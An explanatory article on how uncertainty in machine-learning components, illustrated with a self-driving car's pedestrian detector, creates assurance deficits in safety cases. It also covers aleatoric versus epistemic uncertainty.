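# Sources of uncertainty in machine-learning components and how they become gaps in a safety argument

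## Safety arguments and the gaps in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, nuclear operators, aircraft makers and medical device companies now write safety cases.

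Machine learning fits this practice awkwardly. A conventional program has a written specification that testers can check it against. Developers of a machine-learning component largely replace the specification with a data set and let a model learn the behaviour from examples, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. This leaves doubt about whether the examples resemble the world, whether their labels are right, and how the model will behave on an input unlike any of them. Researchers have classified these uncertainties in several ways, but someone writing a safety case needs to identify the specific places where the argument lacks supporting knowledge and judge whether each gap is tolerable.

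### An argument for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, is the closest published model for a camera-based pedestrian detector in a self-driving vehicle. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released its code and a complete safety case for the learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A radar finds an object ahead and software estimates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network examines the camera image, and the car brakes if the network recognises a pedestrian. The network can miss a pedestrian, or it can detect one who is not there and make the car brake hard for no reason, which the team call ghost braking. Either error can kill. Borg and colleagues rated the missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, which is impossible in a vehicle without a driver.

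The argument starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, which engineers break down until each piece is small enough to support with evidence. SMIRK's lowest-level claims set numerical limits on the network's errors. It must miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. These claims apply only inside the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is limited to rural single-lane roads, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small domain, the safety case required 34 documents, data sets and other artefacts.

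Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The reference text is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in England. Claims appear as "goals", references to evidence as "solutions", and the reasoning that joins a claim to its sub-claims as a "strategy". Contexts, assumptions and justifications complete the set of six elements. One kind of arrow shows support and another attaches context. A much reduced version for the detector, with indentation in place of arrows, looks like this:

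- **Goal:** the vehicle is acceptably safe towards pedestrians
  - **Context:** the description of the operational design domain
  - **Strategy:** argue over each hazard
    - **Assumption:** the hazard list is complete
    - **Goal:** the risk from missed pedestrians is acceptable
      - **Goal:** the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres
        - **Solution:** results on test images kept out of training
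    - **Goal:** the risk from ghost braking is acceptable

SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in the notation "does not establish the truth of that argument".

### What the argument takes for granted

Every link in the diagram is an assertion that somebody could dispute. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) sorts these assertions into three types.

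An *asserted inference* is the step from sub-claims to the claim above them, which is taken to be true, or at least probably true, if the sub-claims are. Such inferences fail more easily than they seem to. For example, a claim about single images can be true while the claim it supports about sequences of images is false. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and misses are independent. It would then miss the pedestrian in two or more images out of five in about 4% of sequences, while SMIRK's requirement allows 1%. Real misses probably cluster, since consecutive images look alike, and this would raise the percentage further.

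An *asserted context* is a claim that background information fits the safety argument it is attached to. For example, someone who attaches a hazard list asserts that the listed hazards are the relevant ones, and someone who attaches a description of the operational design domain asserts that it matches the roads on which the vehicle will drive.

An *asserted solution* is the step from evidence to claim. Hawkins and colleagues split it into trustworthiness (whether the testers followed the procedure, on the right version of the software) and appropriateness (whether this sort of test bears on this claim), and note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. The difference is large for a learned component, because a test can be properly run and reported but use images that are wrong for the claim.

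Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, wrote this step out formally for a pedestrian recogniser. Slightly simplified, it runs:

*E*(*s*) > measurement target ⇒ *ρ*(*G*) > required performance

Here *s* is the test sample, *E*(*s*) is the score on it, and *ρ*(*G*) is the probability that the model meets its safety guarantees on inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. Testers measure the left-hand side, but the safety case depends on the right-hand side, and the arrow represents the assertion that the first supports the second. Burton and colleagues argue that accepting this assertion requires believing that the sample is representative and can expose the faults that matter, that the score tracks real performance, and that the result extends to the whole input domain, including to causes of failure that nobody has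 identified.

### Separating safety from confidence

Safety-case writers usually put their reasons for believing an assertion into the same argument as everything else. Hawkins and colleagues complained that writers had come to decide what to include by asking "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?", to which the answer is nearly always yes. Arguments grew long and rambling, which hid their weak spots. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review, which Hawkins quotes, called that safety case "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise" that had missed the key dangers.

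Their remedy was to write two arguments. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and its parts that have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard, such as the claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians. The *confidence argument* gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument, such as the proper training of the people who labelled the test images. Together they make up the *assurance argument*. Doubt about whether the assurance argument is complete and valid, which some call *assurance uncertainty*, differs from the detector's uncertainty about a blurred figure at the kerb.

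Assurance claim points connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. Each is a small black square on a link in the diagram, labelled with a reference to the confidence argument for that link. SCSC added them to the 2021 version of its standard. Burton and colleagues placed six on their argument for the pedestrian recogniser. These cover the assumptions about the operating domain and the neighbouring components, the choice of performance benchmarks, the training process, the training data, the test data, and the performance results from the tests.

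At each square, a sceptical reader should come to believe that there are grounds for the assertion, that the people making it have looked for the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues make this case in words and leave numerical confidence to those who find it useful.

### Assurance deficits

An *assurance deficit* is "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence" in a safety argument. Every safety case has some, because perfect confidence is never available. Investigating a deficit may strengthen the argument or weaken it. If nobody has analysed whether a piece of code can loop for ever, for example, the analysis might show that it cannot, or it might find a loop, which would be *counter-evidence*. Hawkins and colleagues see a practical benefit in listing deficits, because people can use the list to decide where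 to look for counter-evidence, a search that otherwise has no boundary.

Burton and colleagues examined one such gap in pedestrian detection. Pedestrians often stand behind prams or street furniture, so a test set should include partly hidden people, and a good score on that set would normally count as sufficient evidence that a network can detect them. The researchers trained a small neural network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. They tracked ten of the network's internal feature maps, chosen because they respond mainly to the lower body. Masking reduced the share of cases in which these maps were active from 80–85% to 5–25%. The experiment did not measure how many more people the network missed, so it does not prove a dangerous weakness. It does show a dependence on visible legs that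 a count of misses and false alarms would not explain, and Burton and colleagues took this as a reason to reassess whether their test data could expose such faults.

A search for deficits finds only the ones somebody thinks of. In *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, Graydon warns about tallies of defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim), such as "3 of 4 defeaters eliminated". Such a tally can look excellent even when the claim is probably false, because nobody listed the defeater that matters.

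Once engineers have found a deficit, Hawkins and colleagues offer them four responses:

- Change the design. The vehicle could carry a second sensor that triggers braking for any solid object, pedestrian or not.
- Change the operation. The operator could keep the vehicle off streets with parked cars, or slow it down there.
- Change the safety argument, for instance by adding an independent source of evidence such as track trials with dummies.
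- Produce more evidence for the confidence argument, such as a larger set of test images with hidden legs.

A design change can create a new gap in the safety argument. SMIRK includes a filter that rejects camera input unlike the training data. This reduces ghost braking, but the filter may also reject a real pedestrian who looks unlike the training data.

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits*, a guidance page for autonomous systems, also lists four strategies, but one of them is to accept the risk. It adds that operators can start with tight restrictions and loosen them as experience accumulates. Hawkins's 2025 method puts more weight on the period after release, with separate arguments about operation and with monitoring for counter-evidence that could not have been available earlier. That suits a learned component, whose worst inputs may appear only in operation.

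### When a gap is tolerable

No developer can close every deficit, so someone eventually has to decide that one may remain. Hawkins and colleagues say this decision should be proportionate, with the effort spent on a deficit reflecting the risk it carries. Their template for a confidence argument offers two ways to show that a remaining deficit is acceptable. The developer can show that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the safety argument has low sensitivity to the deficit, so that little would change if the assertion turned out false. The template's diagram requires at least one of these, but the accompanying text is stricter and lists both, as does their worked example.

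That example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The developers cite the pump's design document in the safety argument, and so assert that it describes the real pump. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the file. On counter-evidence, the developers can reply that there are no field reports of such faults. On sensitivity, they can reply that testing and analysis of the pump as built would reveal an error in the document. Another deficit is that patients might tamper with their pumps. The developers can reply that patients are generally responsible and no tampering has been reported, and that the pump's own consistency checks would very probably catch tampering and raise an alarm.

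In both cases the argument depends mostly on showing that a fault would have been detected if there were one. An absence of reports is informative only if someone would have noticed the fault and reported it. For example, the hazard log in Hawkins's 2025 reworking of the pump omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials until experience with earlier pumps reveals them, and the developers have to add a new claim to the argument.

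The safety argument is harder to make for the detector than for the pump. In a design like SMIRK's, the radar directs the camera component but cannot replace it, so the car does not brake if the network fails to recognise the pedestrian. The argument is therefore highly sensitive to any gap in what is known about the network's misses. Developers must either show that filling the gap is unlikely to reveal a problem, which requires evidence about the cases they know least about, or change the design so that something else catches the misses.

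### Recording a gap and judging it

A deficit in a safety argument is *recordable* if someone can state it and attach it to a particular assertion in the argument. It is *assessable* if someone can also judge how likely counter-evidence is, or how much the argument depends on the assertion. Neither term is established, and the literature mostly leaves the distinction unnamed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) come near it with "residual doubts", the doubts that remain after developers have resolved what they can. In their example, a system tolerates two faults, and there is good evidence that two is enough. More than two faults could still occur. If the developers can explore the consequences and likelihoods of that, the doubt is assessable, though it may still prove intolerable.

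Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that the documentation of defeaters, or doubts about a safety argument, was ad hoc and inconsistent. They write that several published defeaters come down to "Unless it doesn't work." They derived 16 criteria for better documentation and built a template whose fields include the affected claim, the rationale, the severity and the remaining risk. They have tried the template on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

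A shorter record is enough to make a deficit usable. It needs the assertion affected, the missing knowledge, the counter-evidence that might exist, the response, and what would close the gap. Here are two such records for the detector:

| | Hidden legs | Incomplete description of the road |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion affected | Asserted solution: the test results show an acceptable miss rate | Asserted context: the operational design domain covers what the vehicle will meet |
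| Missing knowledge | The miss rate when an object hides the lower body | Which objects and behaviours the description leaves out |
| Possible counter-evidence | A miss rate well above 7% on such images | An incident involving something nobody listed |
| Response | More test images; lower speed beside parked cars until the results are in | Monitoring in operation; a restricted set of routes |
| What would close it | An acceptable miss rate on a representative sample | Nothing known; monitoring can only narrow it |

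Engineers can assess the hidden-legs deficit because they can collect the images and count, and the design shows them how much depends on the result. They can perhaps only record that the description is incomplete, because nobody can estimate the probability of an unlisted object, and how much it would weaken the argument depends on what the object is.

Neither record could have come from a list of uncertainty sources alone, because the safety argument determines whether a source creates a deficit and which kind. Rain on the camera lens, for example, creates no deficit if the vehicle reliably stays parked in wet weather. If the vehicle drives in rain and the test images are all dry, there is a gap in an asserted solution. If the rules forbid driving in rain but nobody knows whether the vehicle can tell that it is raining, the gap is in an asserted context, and more test images will not close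 it. The open question is how far the existing classifications of uncertainty help an engineer to identify the deficits that a source creates and then to assess them.

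## Uncertainty in the system and uncertainty in the argument about it

Engineers use the word "uncertainty" for different things. When a child stands behind a parked van, whether the child will step into the road is uncertainty in the environment, which no improvement to the detector can remove. The camera captures only part of the child's head, and the detector outputs a pedestrian with a score of 0.6, which expresses its prediction uncertainty about that image. The people who approved the vehicle know that the detector met its 7% limit on missed pedestrians in testing, but they do not know whether it meets the limit on streets like this one. Assurance uncertainty is this kind of doubt among the people who rely on the safety argument. A better camera may reduce prediction uncertainty but increase assurance uncertainty, because the old test results came from the old camera.

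### Two imaginary detectors

Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians. Its developers measured this on a million pedestrian images drawn at random from the roads and hours in which the vehicle will drive, they checked every label, and nothing about those roads will change. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 29.9% to 30.1%. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) The detector is bad, but there is hardly any assurance uncertainty about it. An engineer could still build a safe vehicle around it, for instance by adding a second sensor whose misses are unrelated to the detector's, because the engineer knows how much the second sensor must compensate for.

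Now suppose another detector misses only one pedestrian in 100,000, but the only evidence is a demonstration in which it found all 20 people who walked past. Even if those 20 were a fair sample, the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. The detector would have to find 42 people in a row to show, at the same confidence, that it meets the 7% limit. An assessor should refuse to approve it on this evidence, even though its true miss rate is far below the limit.

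In *Uncertainty* (2016), the economist Sheila Dow contrasts two accounts of the concept. In the first, the degree of uncertainty is a quantifiable measure of how incomplete someone's knowledge is. In the second, which comes from John Maynard Keynes, nobody can eliminate uncertainty even in principle, and its degree depends on the grounds for belief. Those grounds can be strong for a poor detector's miss rate and weak for an excellent one's. A safety case therefore has to address both the quality of the detector and the grounds for believing in it. In a 2023 seminar, the safety researcher Simon Burton called these "properties of the product" and "properties of the argument".

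### Burton and Herd's categories

Burton and Herd (2023) worked out how the two are connected in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. They count as uncertainty any shortfall from complete, deterministic knowledge of a system, an ideal that nobody reaches. To sort it, they adapt three categories that Lovell had devised in 1995 for human decision-makers:

- Lovell's "world" becomes uncertainty in the *environment*. Traffic is complicated, and the people in it act unpredictably.
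- "Evidence" becomes uncertainty of *observations*, since "evidence" already has a meaning in safety cases. A camera has limited resolution, a limited field of view and a noisy signal.
- "Decision maker" becomes uncertainty in the *technical system*. Lovell had in mind poor memory, lack of time and mistaken mental models. The counterpart in the detector is a network that has learned an incomplete idea of what pedestrians look like.

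For a machine-learning component, these become uncertainty about the input space and the task, the data, and the model. This uncertainty leads to weaknesses in the component's specification or performance.

Assurance uncertainty is a further category, which for Burton and Herd covers the evidence, the reasoning, the choice of top-level claim, and whether the argument will still hold in the future. They treat it as a kind of observation uncertainty because assessors observe the detector only through tests, much as the detector receives information about the street only through a camera. The comparison fits test results better than reasoning. If an argument makes a faulty inference from single images to sequences of images, observing the detector more closely does not fix the inference, but a careful reader can find the fault in the written argument.

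### The safety contract and the assurance gap

Burton and Herd write what the argument has to establish as a contract:

for every input *i* in *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

*I* is the set of all possible inputs, and *M*(*i*) is the model's output for input *i*. *A* stands for assumptions about the operational design domain and the rest of the system, and *G* for the guarantees the output must satisfy. For the pedestrian detector, *A* might require daylight, dry weather, a working camera and a pedestrian within 50 metres. *G* might require a box around that pedestrian, accurate enough for the car to brake in time.

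An input that violates the assumptions *A* cannot break the contract. If *A* requires daylight, for example, the detector can miss someone at night without breaking the contract, and the car may still hit that person. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) therefore calls for additional arguments that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation.

No realistic network satisfies the contract for every input, so Burton and Herd ask for a high enough probability instead. Their acceptance condition is:

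(sum of Pr(*i*) over inputs where *A* and *G* both hold) ÷ (sum of Pr(*i*) over inputs where *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

Pr(*i*) is the probability of meeting input *i* in the operational design domain, and *AC* is the acceptance criterion. The left-hand side is the probability that the guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold. A limit of 7% on misses corresponds to an *AC* of 0.93.

The weighting by Pr(*i*) can determine whether a network is acceptable. Suppose a network misses 2% of fully visible pedestrians and 30% of partly hidden ones. On a rural road where 10% of pedestrians are partly hidden, it misses 4.8% overall and passes. In a town where 25% are partly hidden, it misses 9% and fails. Acceptability therefore depends on where the network is used, and a safety case made for one place needs further argument before it can be applied to another.

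Nobody knows Pr(*i*) for a public road. Testers have a finite set of samples *j*, from which they calculate an estimated failure rate:

*λ* = (number of samples where *A* holds and *G* fails) ÷ (number of samples where *A* holds)

This formula gives every sample the same weight. If partly hidden people make up only 5% of the pedestrians in the test set, the estimate for the detector above is 3.4%, compared with 4.8% on the rural road and 9% in town.

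Testers often have to make a further substitution, because they cannot always measure *G* directly. They measure properties *P* that they believe go along with it, such as how far the detector's box overlaps the box that a human labeller drew. Burton and Herd put the two substitutions together:

share of samples satisfying *A* on which *P* holds ≈ probability that *G* holds, given *A*

The *assurance gap* is the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate. The earlier version by Burton and colleagues had an arrow from a test score to real performance. The new version identifies two ways that inference can fail: the samples may not represent the inputs, and the properties may not represent the guarantees.

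A gap between the test set and the road does little harm if engineers know its size. If they know that partly hidden people are half as common in the test set as on the rural road, they can reweight the results and get 4.8%. Assurance uncertainty arises when they do not know the size or direction of the gap.

### Levels of uncertainty and degrees of severity

Statistics can measure only some parts of this gap. Burton and Herd separate the parts using a hierarchy from Dow's *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2012). The first four levels are below, each with an example for the pedestrian detector.

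| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outcome, because the world is partly random; variance measures this | Whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian, if it misses 5% of them |
| 2 | How far to believe a statement on the evidence given; confidence intervals are the main tool | Whether the true miss rate is close to the 5% found in the test |
| 3 | Whether the evidence behind the probability is complete | Whether the test set has enough people whose legs are hidden |
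| 4 | How the situation is structured; people can at best rank their knowledge subjectively | Whether anyone has identified the features that make a pedestrian hard to detect |

Burton and Herd associate levels 1 and 2 with the *integrity* of the evidence and level 3 with its *validity*. At level 4, reliable numbers are no longer available and judgement has to be mostly qualitative. In principle, the levels never end. *How Uncertain Do We Need to Be?* (Williamson, 2014) points out that uncertainty escalates however a forecaster expresses it, and Burton and Herd speak of an "uncertainty escalator".

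Uncertainty at any level can be slight or serious. Burton and Herd borrow a severity scale from *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013), a work of decision theory. *Types of Uncertainty* compares a coin of unknown bias with a coin found to be fair after 1,000 tosses. Nobody knows how either coin will land next, but only for the tested coin is there a good basis for putting the probability of heads at one half.

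The scale has four degrees. They are easiest to compare on a single question, such as how often the detector misses people whose legs are hidden:

- *Certainty:* the answer is given or known. The vehicle exists only in a simulator that can produce a fixed set of scenes, and the developers have run them all.
- *Mild uncertainty:* there is enough information for a precise judgement. The developers have counted misses on a large, representative sample.
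- *Severe uncertainty:* there is enough only for a partial or imprecise judgement. The developers have sixty images from one town and would say "somewhere between 5% and 40%".
- *Ignorance:* there is no relevant information. Nobody has tested such images, or nobody has thought of hidden legs at all.

A person can have different degrees of uncertainty about different questions at the same time. Bradley and Drechsler point out that someone who has been given the probabilities is certain about them but still mildly uncertain about what will happen. The developers of the poor detector are in nearly this position, since they know the 30% figure but not whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian. Burton and Herd's version of the scale partly loses this distinction because it redefines certainty as full knowledge of the real-world system, which would rule out certainty about anything on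 a public road.

Burton and Herd combine the scales to define a high-confidence safety argument as one whose assertions carry only mild uncertainty at each of the first four levels. A large test set alone falls far short of this demanding standard.

### What a narrow confidence interval leaves open

Suppose the developers of the detector that misses 2% of visible and 30% of partly hidden pedestrians test it on 100,000 pedestrian images, of which 5% show partly hidden people. They find a miss rate of 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3% to 3.5%. Almost no uncertainty remains at level 2. But the true miss rate is 4.8% on the rural road and 9% in town, both far outside the interval. Testing on another million images from the same source would narrow the interval, but it would stay near 3.4%.

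The interval also depends on the images being independent. If the 100,000 images show only 2,000 different people, with 50 consecutive images of each, and the detector finds each person in either all 50 images or none, then the developers effectively have 2,000 independent observations. The interval widens to between about 2.6% and 4.2%. The formula cannot account for this because it assumes independence. Burton and Herd similarly point out that a team may have a known statistical confidence interval for its evidence of robustness and still be unable to justify the assumptions that make the interval relevant to the claim.

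Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, when they put numbers on a claim about a traffic-cone detector. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. In subjective logic, a calculus that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the uncertainty is *W* ÷ (*r* + *s* + *W*), where *r* and *s* count successes and failures and *W* is usually 2. This gave 0.9558 for belief, 0.0434 for disbelief and only 0.0008 for uncertainty. Herd and colleagues then added uncertainty to cover what they did not know about the quality of the data set. They could not work out how much to add from the cone count, because the count bears on level 2 and the quality of the data set belongs to level 3 or above.

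Burton and Herd applied the levels to an argument for a neural-network pedestrian detector. They gave the worst rating to the claim that developers have defined the input space well enough. No complete account exists of what counts as a pedestrian, so the input space can only be defined qualitatively, and the definition may hide severe uncertainty or ignorance at level 4. They placed the completeness of the safety requirements at level 3. They suggest requiring the detector to find every obstacle, human or not, restricting where the vehicle drives, and continuing to collect observations after release. The ratings come from reasoning about an example, and Burton and Herd did not test whether different assessors would agree on them. Agreement matters because the scale is supposed to help people judge gaps.

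They also concluded that a convincing argument may be possible in an unpredictable environment if the system is well understood, and for an opaque network if the task is simple and well defined. They considered a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023 when the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. In his seminar, Burton put neural networks for pedestrian prediction at the difficult end of the range and linear regression for "virtual sensors" (values that software calculates from other measurements) at the easy end.

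### Software principles and causal models

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, ask what is missing before autonomous AI-based systems can reach the level of integrity expected of conventional safety-critical ones. They look for gaps against the "4+1" principles of software safety assurance. Four of these principles concern the software:

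- Safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards.
- The intent of those requirements must survive as engineers break them down into detail.
- The software must satisfy them.
- Engineers must identify and mitigate any hazardous behaviour that the software introduces.

The "+1" principle is that confidence in meeting the other four principles must be proportionate to the risk. It concerns the argument, so ordinary software engineering already distinguished between the system and the argument about it.

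Machine learning makes each principle harder to follow. For the pedestrian detector, requirements depend on an incomplete definition of "pedestrian". Engineers cannot trace the intent of a requirement through successive designs, because training produces millions of numerical weights in one step. Tests show only that the detector satisfies its requirements on the samples tested. A network can also learn hazardous behaviour that no engineer designed, such as relying on visible legs. Each of these problems adds to assurance uncertainty, so the "+1" becomes both harder to meet and more important.

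Causal modelling is one remedy. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-verifiable model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, covering the environment, the context and the system's internal state. The model builds on structural causal models, which express each variable as a function of its direct causes.

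The two-road example shows why this might help. Suppose the developers have good reason to believe that being partly hidden causes misses, and that a town differs from a rural road only in how many people are partly hidden. They can carry over the rates of 2% and 30%, count the partly hidden people in the town, and predict the 9% miss rate without repeating the whole test. The prediction fails if the causal model omits something, such as low sun between tall buildings. Using the model therefore replaces a vague doubt about whether the test set is representative with a specific doubt about whether the list of causes is complete. The specific doubt is easier for a reviewer to work with, but it is still at level 4. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti expect that combining their extensions in one framework will go only some way towards reducing the gaps.

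### When the detector's uncertainty becomes evidence

One objection to separating the system from the argument so firmly is that many components estimate their own uncertainty while running, and engineers use these estimates as evidence of safety. If the detector's uncertainty estimate for an image helps to show that the vehicle is safe, the two levels no longer seem separate.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use runtime estimates in this way in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. In their example, a component recognises stop signs, and a safety violation occurs only if it misses a sign without warning that it may be wrong. The probability of a violation must stay below 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999. Misses that come with a warning do not count as violations, so a component that is good at flagging its likely errors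 can meet a target even if its raw error rate is too high.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) similarly ties runtime uncertainty to an argument by computing confidence values for particular solutions in a safety case. Herd and colleagues go further and change the argument during operation. They attach indicators to claims, and confidence in a claim rises while its indicator stays within limits and drops as soon as the indicator goes outside them.

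These methods connect prediction uncertainty with assurance uncertainty, but the two remain different. A warning about one image is an output of the component, while using such warnings in an argument requires evidence that they catch enough of the errors. Burton's 2022 framework therefore lists prediction certainty among the properties that developers may have to guarantee. For example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

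Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 5% of people and warnings accompany 90% of the misses. Only 0.5% of pedestrians are then missed without warning. If most misses involve people with hidden legs, and warnings accompany only half of those, the true figure could be nearly five times as high. That possibility is an assurance deficit in an asserted solution, and the team can record it like any other:

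| | Warnings from the detector |
|---|---|
| Assertion affected | Asserted solution: test results show that warnings accompany 90% of misses |
| Missing knowledge | How often warnings accompany misses of people with hidden legs |
| Possible counter-evidence | Many such misses without a warning |
| Response | Test the warnings separately on such images; lower speed beside parked cars until the results are in |
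| What would close it | An acceptable rate of misses without warning on a representative sample |

Herd and colleagues' indicator compares the cones that the detector missed with the cones that were actually there. A simulator supplies the true number of cones, but a vehicle on a real road needs another source. The indicator therefore has a deficit of its own, because the argument then depends on how good that source is.

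Kläs and colleagues also include the chance that the component is operating outside its intended scope, for instance because the car has crossed from Germany into France. They cannot test all such situations, so they assume that the component always fails in them. If they put the chance of being outside the scope at 0.0005, the failure rate they can allow within it falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. This puts a number on uncertainty that would otherwise be at level 4, but the number rests partly on expert judgement, since statistics alone usually cannot supply it. Bradley and Drechsler argue more generally that people can often turn one kind of uncertainty into another, but only by making it more severe. In the stop-sign example, uncertainty about what lies outside the scope has become uncertainty about a probability, and anyone relying on the argument has to ask how the experts estimated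 that probability.

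## Randomness, lack of knowledge and unknown unknowns

The most common classification of uncertainty separates randomness from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin *alea* (dice), is randomness in the thing being predicted. *Epistemic* uncertainty, from the Greek *episteme* (knowledge), is what the predictor does not know but could learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

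Safety engineers would have much less work if they could cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because they could then treat the aleatoric part as a property of the road and list the epistemic part as assurance deficits.

### Definitions in risk analysis and machine learning

Risk analysts, who usually write "aleatory" rather than "aleatoric", needed to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty for events such as earthquakes. A US committee on seismic hazards defined aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon, and epistemic uncertainty as the result of incomplete knowledge that limits people's ability to model the phenomenon. Further study can reduce only the epistemic part. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) attributes aleatory uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty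 to the observer who analyses it.

Machine-learning researchers took up the terms later. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) cites uses from 2012 and 2014 and attributes the terms' popularity to work on neural networks in 2016 and 2017. It also argues that researchers have used the two words for so many different quantities that the distinction has become incoherent.

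Hüllermeier and Waegeman's version divides up the uncertainty in a single prediction. Suppose a network receives an image *x* and must predict *y*, whether it shows a pedestrian. Three things can leave the answer in doubt:

- Someone who knew the true probability *p*(*y* | *x*) might still not know the answer. If 60% of grey smudges that look exactly like this one are people, nothing in the image shows whether this one is. This part is aleatoric.
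- The type of model that the developers chose may be unable to reproduce *p*(*y* | *x*). Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this *model uncertainty*.
- Training on limited data may not find the best model of that type. This is *approximation uncertainty*.

Epistemic uncertainty consists of model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty. Large neural networks can represent almost any function, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect little model uncertainty from them but a lot of approximation uncertainty where data are sparse.

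Both fields call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but that leaves open which measures count when deciding whether uncertainty can be reduced. A team could collect more images, train a larger network, add a sensor, or wait a second and look again.

### The line depends on the model

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The label is therefore a judgement made within a particular model, and another modeller can label the same uncertainty differently.

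The split between random and epistemic uncertainty can depend on the choice of model. In National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, an expert panel reviewing the seismic committee's work compares two earthquake models for a site in the eastern United States. In one, earthquakes occur at random across a region at a constant average rate. In the other, they come from faults whose number, position and state of stress are unknown. Both models give about the same average hazard and the same total uncertainty, but far more of that uncertainty is epistemic in the fault model. The panel concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

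For some decisions, it does not matter whether uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic. The panel observes that a rational person should accept the same bet before a coin is tossed and after it has landed but is still covered, although the toss changes the uncertainty from aleatory to epistemic. The relevant question is whether new information could later force an expensive change, such as strengthening a finished building or recalling a fleet of cars.

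Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider it useful to separate randomness from lack of knowledge, because doing so shows which uncertainties people might reduce and because shared ignorance makes random events depend on one another. Suppose a team thinks the pedestrian detector's miss rate is equally likely to be 2% or 12%. The chance of missing the next pedestrian is then 7%. If the team treats the 7% as pure randomness, it will put the chance of missing two unrelated pedestrians in a row at 0.49%. The correct figure is 0.74%, because a first miss makes it more likely that the rate is 12%. Over 1,000 pedestrians, the team would expect about 70 misses, but there will probably be close to 20 or close to 120. A wrong belief about the detector affects every car in a fleet at once, so it doesn't average out as randomness largely does.

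### A child behind a parked van

Suppose a car with one forward camera approaches a parked van that may hide a child. If a child stands behind 2% of such vans and nothing in the image shows which ones, even the best possible network can only assign each van a 2% probability. This uncertainty is aleatoric for this camera, because a million more images from it would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not show which vans hide a child.

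Now suppose that a second camera, on a lamp post across the street, can see behind the van and sends its picture to the car. The car can then find out whether the child is there. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this effect with two classes that overlap when a learner has one feature and separate when it has two. They add that extra features generally raise epistemic uncertainty, because the learner needs more data to fit a model. The lamp-post camera also introduces new uncertainty, because the developers have not measured its miss rate and its radio link may fail.

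The car can also manage without a second sensor if it slows down and moves away from the kerb, because its own camera will soon have a view around the van. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made a similar argument about engineering decisions taken in sequence, and ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* applies it to chatbots that can ask follow-up questions. The uncertainty counts as epistemic while the decision-maker can still look for information, and becomes aleatory when the search stops. A team that sets the car's speed past parked vans therefore also decides how much of the uncertainty is aleatory.

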